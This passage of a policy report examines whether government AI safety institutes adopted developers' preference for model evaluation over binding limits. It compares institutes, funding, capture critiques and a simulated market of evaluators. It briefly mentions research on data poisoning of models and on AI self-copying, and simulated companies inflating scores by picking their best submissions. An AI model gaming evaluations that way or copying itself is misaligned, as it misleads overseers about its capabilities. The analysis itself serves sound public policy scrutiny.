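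On 6 December, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The two positions are compatible, since a power to test a model when ministers see a reason is different from a duty to test every model. They also fit *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), which describes a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

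Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. This risk is real, and Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller. The EU's experience will show how large the risk is. If developers keep releasing their best models there despite the AI Office's powers, the warning will look overstated. There is little evidence so far, and in September the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

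### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, proposes putting an independent assessor between developers and the US government. In it, Mingyan Liu criticises the part of Executive Order 14409 that lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

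Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term contract research for government agencies. The candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not rely on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

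An extra assessor would take time and money. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But an outside review would have to fit within the order's 30-day access period or extend it.

The proposal deals well with financial dependence on developers. It does less to secure access, because a company could still decline to take part. The centres would also depend on the Defense Department for their work. Officials reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing, so even centres independent of the companies could be unable to publish results that embarrass the government.

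### Published terms and public computers

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that receive powerful models early. Governments could likewise publish the terms of their access agreements, including how many days testers get, which version they receive, who can delay publication, and whether the government must announce a refusal. The British public would then have learned about Mythos 5.1 from an official notice instead of the press. Publishing the terms would cost little, but a developer may promise less in public than in private, and some technical terms would have to stay secret.

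Public computing power would help with a different part of the problem by letting researchers run open models, or train small models from scratch and control everything that goes into them, as in the poisoning study. Researchers could not realistically use it to reproduce a frontier model. Training a model that needed 100 times as many operations as the computing cap in the earlier example would occupy that example's cluster for nearly eight years. A government could buy a much larger cluster, but it would then be paying to build the kind of system whose risks it wanted to study.

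## Whether institutes adopted the developers' preference for evaluation: the cases compared

Proposals to improve institutes' access to models assume that institutes should be testing them. Some critics dispute this, arguing that developers prefer evaluation because it lets them keep building, and that governments have adopted this preference and lent it their authority. Public research does match developers' priorities in one respect, since very little of it concerns structural constraints, but this does not show that the companies caused the match.

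### How testing could take the place of rules

Yew and Judge make the most detailed version of this argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways a company can reduce what a law costs it. The company can avoid the law, as file-sharing networks tried to avoid copyright, or change it, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques, including evaluations, can also change the law.

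They describe a loop. Developers present evaluation as rigorous, so a company can promise to add protections if tests show that its model has become dangerously capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such policies. But developers also present the science of evaluation as young. OpenAI told officials in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that governments should help to develop them. A year later, in response to a Californian safety bill, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Government institutes then work to improve the tests, as do university and independent researchers, some of them with grants from the companies. This research makes the companies' voluntary policies look more scientific, without anyone having to decide that the science is ready for a law.

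Public institutes matter to the argument because a company cannot vouch convincingly for its own tests. Yew and Judge fear that an institute's job can change from making AI safe to persuading the public that the companies' own arrangements are enough. They compare this to credit rating agencies, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits the British institute poorly because taxpayers fund it. Yew and Judge write that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute money, but their only source is a press article. The known contributions went to the Alignment Project, and OpenAI's came after their paper.

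An evaluation can find a real danger and still make a law look unnecessary. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or that developers are insincere.

Testing may also suit large companies better than small ones. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) said that a large company might want its existing practices written into law because its competitors would then have to spend more to catch up. A developer that already employs an evaluation team would gain this advantage from a rule requiring evaluations.

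The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the kind of testing the government institutes do. When the British institute was renamed in February 2025, the group's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could approve military AI systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The AI Now Institute has also called capability evaluations and red-teaming a "weak substitute" for the established testing of defence systems.

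Established testing checks whether a system is fit for a particular use, such as landing an aircraft. A capability evaluation measures what a general-purpose model can do, so a model could do well without anyone having shown that it is fit for a particular job. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) predicts a "race to the bottom" in how officials judge the risks of using such models in national security. The paper calls for stricter testing, tied to limits on use, rather than an end to evaluation.

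### Critics who want a halt, and critics concerned with present harms

Some people who fear human extinction from AI reject evaluation, at least as a priority. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, criticizes the British institute among others. The author mainly objects that evaluators let a company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Because leading experts have warned of extinction and disagree widely about how likely it is, the author thinks companies should instead have to prove their research safe before they continue. The British institute says it cannot certify that a system is safe, so its tests could not provide that proof.

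The essay also argues that evaluations achieve little without rules that require action on the results. The author knew of no company that had been forced to delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a near exception, but the warning behind them reportedly came from Amazon. The author thinks evaluation takes talent and money away from the campaign for such rules. The author also says that evaluators avoid criticising companies for fear of losing access to models, but the evidence comes from unnamed insiders.

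Researchers concerned with present harms think safety testing focuses on the wrong things. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations dominate AI safety, and that the label can give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* observes that politicians used the phrase "safe AI" to unite people worried about extinction with those worried about workers, the climate and civil rights, and warns that this could narrow policy. *Brainrot* (2026) names addiction and skill loss as neglected risks, and links current safety priorities to "corporate-led initiatives".

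A language model may pass every test of whether it helps people make biological weapons and still reject qualified applicants because of their race when an employer uses it to sort job applications. Testing the model before release might not reveal this problem, because it depends partly on how the employer uses the model. Araujo and colleagues reported a similar criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, which argued that testing models in isolation cannot show their effects in every setting.

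People who want to halt AI development would limit what companies may build, while critics of AI's present harms mostly want limits on how organisations may use it. The British institute has partly answered those critics by studying persuasion and emotional reliance on AI, but it chose not to focus on bias.

### What interviews and news reports show about influence

The best interview evidence on how companies influence AI policy comes from Wei and colleagues, who conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five people from universities and research organisations, six from American civil society and four from European think tanks. One interview was with a group. None of those interviewed then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy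 and asked which mattered most.

| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Affecting which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or working with researchers whose work informs policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing only what helps | 9 |
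| Status | Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage that officials read | 7 |

Several examples of agenda-setting resemble the critique of evaluation. Interviewees said companies promoted their own voluntary policies as a model for regulation and chose the measures others used to judge their systems. The former staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than officials do. A British interviewee added that turning a political question into a technical one can exclude groups with a stake in the answer.

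Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that protect large companies from competition, a concern that came up in only three interviews. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry.

These results apply only indirectly to institutes, because the interviews were about American policy as a whole and the American institute was only a few months old at the time. The counts show how many interviewees considered a form of influence important, not how often it worked.

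*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searches 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances. One of the mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing of an issue. But 25 of the articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 articles they chose no mechanism in common, so they settled their differences by discussion. The study is useful as a list of what to look for, but the researchers say it does not measure how much capture occurs.

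Companies can also influence institutes through the research that government scientists read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most university computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.

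### A simulation of evaluators who depend on developers' money

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* because no real evaluator can be observed both with and without developers' money. Over 40 monthly rounds, six AI companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes the companies' scores, and customers, investors, a regulator and the media react. In some runs the companies follow fixed rules, and in others language models make their decisions.

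In one experiment, the evaluator became a business that charged companies for each submission. Paying companies learned early what would score well on new tests. A company could also submit several times in a round and keep only its best score, which raises results through luck alone. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of two points across attempts, the best of ten attempts will on average be about three points above its true level.

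The researchers compared runs with and without this arrangement. In both pairs where language models made the decisions, charging fees slightly widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served customers. One company gained an average of eight percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its budget by about two points. The effect on competition was unclear, because the market became less concentrated in these two pairs of runs but more concentrated in 30 rule-based ones, and neither result was statistically firm. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test, not predictions about a real market.

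The simulation only partly fits publicly funded institutes. Taxpayers fund the American and British institutes, so the institutes do not lose a fee if a developer dislikes a result. They also do much of their testing privately, some of it in classified settings, whereas the simulated evaluator publishes a ranking that customers and investors use. Dave and colleagues did not model private or classified testing. They say the simulation could be used to study Britain's pre-release agreements, but they have not yet tried this.

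The closest parallel is that institutes depend on developers for access to models. A developer that decides which version of a model an institute receives can choose the one it expects to do best, much as the simulated companies keep their best score. Institutes keep some questions secret so that developers can't learn the tests in advance. The Alignment Project takes developers' money, but it pays for research and does not score the donors' models.

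### Four explanations for the match

At least four things could explain why public research resembles what developers prefer. Each predicts a different pattern:

- *Company influence.* If developers persuaded institutes to prefer evaluation, priorities should change after a developer makes a request or starts to pay. When a developer and a government disagree, the developer should sometimes win.
- *Shared background.* If staff brought their interests from the same laboratories and research groups, priorities should follow people from job to job, without any request from a company. They should include topics of little commercial value, and institutes that recruit elsewhere should choose differently.
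- *State aims.* If governments want security and economic growth, they will pay for tests of security threats and avoid limiting an industry they hope will expand. Priorities should change with ministers and international rivalries, even when developers object.
- *A limited mandate.* If an institute may measure but not regulate, it should concentrate on measurement from its first day, whoever joins and whichever party governs. Agencies that can make rules should study more than measurement.

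All four explanations predict that few institutes will study a cap on computing power, so the absence of such research cannot show which is right. Only cases where their predictions differ can help distinguish them.

The explanations can also overlap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, common among policymakers since 2022, that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes an administration trying to minimise existing and proposed rules. These are government aims, but interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned officials that regulation would help China win an AI race. A minister who holds this view may have reached it independently or heard it from a company.

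### Seven cases side by side

The table compares seven ways in which developers take part in public safety work. "None known" means that no published programme covers structural constraints.

| Case | Channel | Who pays | Who chooses topics | What is published | Structural constraints studied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Membership and task groups | NIST runs it; members pay their own staff | NIST; members argue for questions within groups | Member list, group titles and some draft outlines; few records of meetings | None known in 11 groups |
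| US institute's agreements | Access to models | US government | Commerce secretary and White House set the subject; choice of tests undisclosed | Some evaluations; officials reportedly ordered a halt in June 2026 | None known |
| Staff at the UK institute | Hiring of former developer staff | UK government | Institute's leaders, within limits set by ministers | Research agenda and senior posts; not secondees' employers | Not among its six risk areas |
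| UK joint research | Shared studies and safeguard testing | Both sides; costs mostly undisclosed | Both sides; origin of the idea known for one study | Papers, summaries and some agreements | None known |
| Alignment Project | Co-funding | UK government, developers and other backers | Institute wrote the agenda; funders may score proposals | Agenda and funded projects; few of the backers' contributions | Outside its two main challenges |
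| China's institutions | Industry alliance and standards committees | No company named as a funder of CnAISDA | State bodies lead; companies help draft standards | Commitments and frameworks; mostly anonymous test results | None known |
| Submissions to research plans | Letters and comments | Each sender pays for its own; governments fund the research | Officials | Most letters and the final plans; seldom officials' reasons | Not for American developers in the 2025 plan |

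The NIST consortium best fits the limited-mandate explanation. NIST committed it to measurement before it had any members, and the consortium has kept that focus under two presidents. State aims explain what changed, since the words "safety" and "fairness" disappeared soon after a new president took office.

The government's own aims also explain most of what happened to the US institute's agreements. If companies had influence, we would expect developers to sometimes win disagreements with the government, but OpenAI did not get the stronger, more open institute it had asked for. Company influence better explains the shorter review period in the final executive order, though no developer is known to have asked for that change.

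Shared background is best supported as an explanation for the UK institute's staff and the Alignment Project. Research on self-copying AI reached the institute through specialists who had already tested for self-copying with developers. Debate, which has no obvious product, reached the Alignment Project's agenda through people at the institute and collaborators who had worked on it before. But people with similar careers can disagree. Khlaaf had worked with both OpenAI and the British taskforce before she became a critic of the institute's industry partnerships. The argument in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* also relies on personal ties between evaluators and developers. One commenter replied that such ties are only weak evidence unless they have affected someone's work.

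The UK's joint research supports no single explanation. Public researchers designed the experiments behind the central idea of the data-poisoning study, which counts against company control. Google DeepMind's account of the joint research topics suggests some company influence, but the institute had already worked on two of them. The institute's turn towards security in 2025 fits state aims better than company influence, because ministers announced it and no company is known to have requested it.

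China is a useful comparison because CnAISDA has no known company members and does not appear to recruit from American laboratories. It still has no known programme on structural constraints, and the most likely reason seems to be that the government wants growth and a place in international talks. Company influence may explain why the industry alliance left out the red lines agreed in Seoul, though the ministry that guides the alliance had its own reasons to prefer looser wording.

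The letters on America's AI Action Plan are the best evidence for company influence, because some of the plan's phrases match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But officials ignored or softened the two requests that would have placed new duties on developers. So state aims explain the plan's lack of constraints better than they explain its wording.

Company influence is therefore easier to see in details, such as wording and safeguard tests, than in the choice of testing over limits. Companies may have influenced that choice earlier. Araujo and colleagues cite the April 2023 announcement of the taskforce that became the British institute. The announcement's title described a taskforce to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI, but later that year the taskforce was concentrating on evaluation. The chief executives of three developers met the Prime Minister in 2023, and OpenAI asked officials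 that year to develop evaluation methods. Public alarm about AI and the arrival of new staff could also explain the change.

The small number of cases is another reason for caution. Rost warned that the six cases in his comparison could reveal patterns but not causes. The same is true of these seven, especially because three involve the British institute and two involve NIST.

### Public work on limits, and developers who ask for rules

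Some governments have shown interest in structural constraints, and some developers have not opposed binding rules. Neither would be expected if institutes had simply adopted the developers' preference for evaluation.

Several public bodies have considered how to verify limits on AI development. The British government has proposed work on checking compliance with regulation and verifying claims about AI development, and the Singapore Consensus includes monitoring through computing hardware. None of these plans and proposals is a funded institute programme on enforcing a cap, so they are weak evidence against the critics, but they do show that the subject was not excluded from discussion.

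A mandate limited to measurement does not explain why NIST and the British institute have published so little on measuring how much computing power a data centre has used. Either could study this without any power to set a cap. Staff skills and government priorities are likelier reasons.

Developers have sometimes asked for binding rules rather than voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's 2025 letter to the White House and OpenAI's 2026 plan for the American institute both accepted mandatory testing under certain conditions. Both are still consistent with a preference for evaluation over structural constraints, because the requirement they accepted was testing, and OpenAI's plan left the final decision about release with the company.

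In September 2026 some technology leaders went further and called for AI development to slow down, which would be a structural constraint if governments enforced it. A company risks little by making such a call until a government offers to act on it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the calls raised questions about whether the leaders were able and willing to control the technology. Her colleague Sarah Myers West said executives were warning of danger while cutting investment in basic security. Interviewees had earlier told Wei and colleagues that a company might support regulation for several reasons, including real concern for public safety and a wish to embarrass a competitor.

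The Alignment Project is a stronger counterexample to the claim that developers' money leads to more testing, because most of its publicly described projects develop methods or theory. However, the fund leaves out limits on AI development.

### Whether limits need test results

The main reply to the critics is that governments will need evaluations if they ever want to impose limits. Commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argued that lawmakers hesitate to require tests that nobody knows how to perform, but that if evaluators already exist, a law only has to make cooperation compulsory. One commenter also wrote that evaluators had helped pass AI laws in several places, but gave no details.

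The same commenter pointed to the history of drug regulation. American law did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster. By then, officials had years of experience with weaker rules. On this view, the institutes are building the skills that a stronger regulator would need. The example also supports the critics' argument, because the officials' skills alone did not produce the stronger law.

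Some limits depend on test results more than others. A licence based on a model's abilities requires test results. Governments could cap computing power without them, but would still need evidence to justify the cap and decide how high to set it. Courts can impose liability after harm has occurred, and test results may help show whether the developer should have foreseen it.

The ControlAI adviser answers that the experts' warnings already justify a halt. The two sides therefore disagree about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, five of which are dangerous, and tests detect four of the five with no false alarms. If companies may release every model that has not failed a test, one dangerous model reaches the public. If they must first prove that each model is safe, and no test can prove it, all 100 models stay unreleased, including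 the 95 harmless ones. Better tests would reduce the risk under the first rule, but under the second, no model could be released unless the tests could prove it safe.

A government could prevent evaluation from becoming an excuse for delay by deciding in advance which results would lead to which limits. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Request for Information* asked NIST to consider "minimum criteria for unacceptable risks", which could serve this purpose. None of the consortium's published groups has that task.

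Companies have set such triggers for themselves. Myers West described Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a pledge to stop building if the company could no longer keep its systems safe. According to press reports collected by the AI Now Institute in early 2026, Anthropic loosened the pledge as competition grew. A company can relax its own trigger when keeping to it becomes expensive, but it would have to persuade lawmakers to relax one set by law.

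Binding limits would also carry a risk of capture. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that companies could steer safety regulation to their own advantage. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect established companies, and prefers general law, such as liability for harm and fraud. Companies can lobby even over a numerical limit on computing power. A European think-tank researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.
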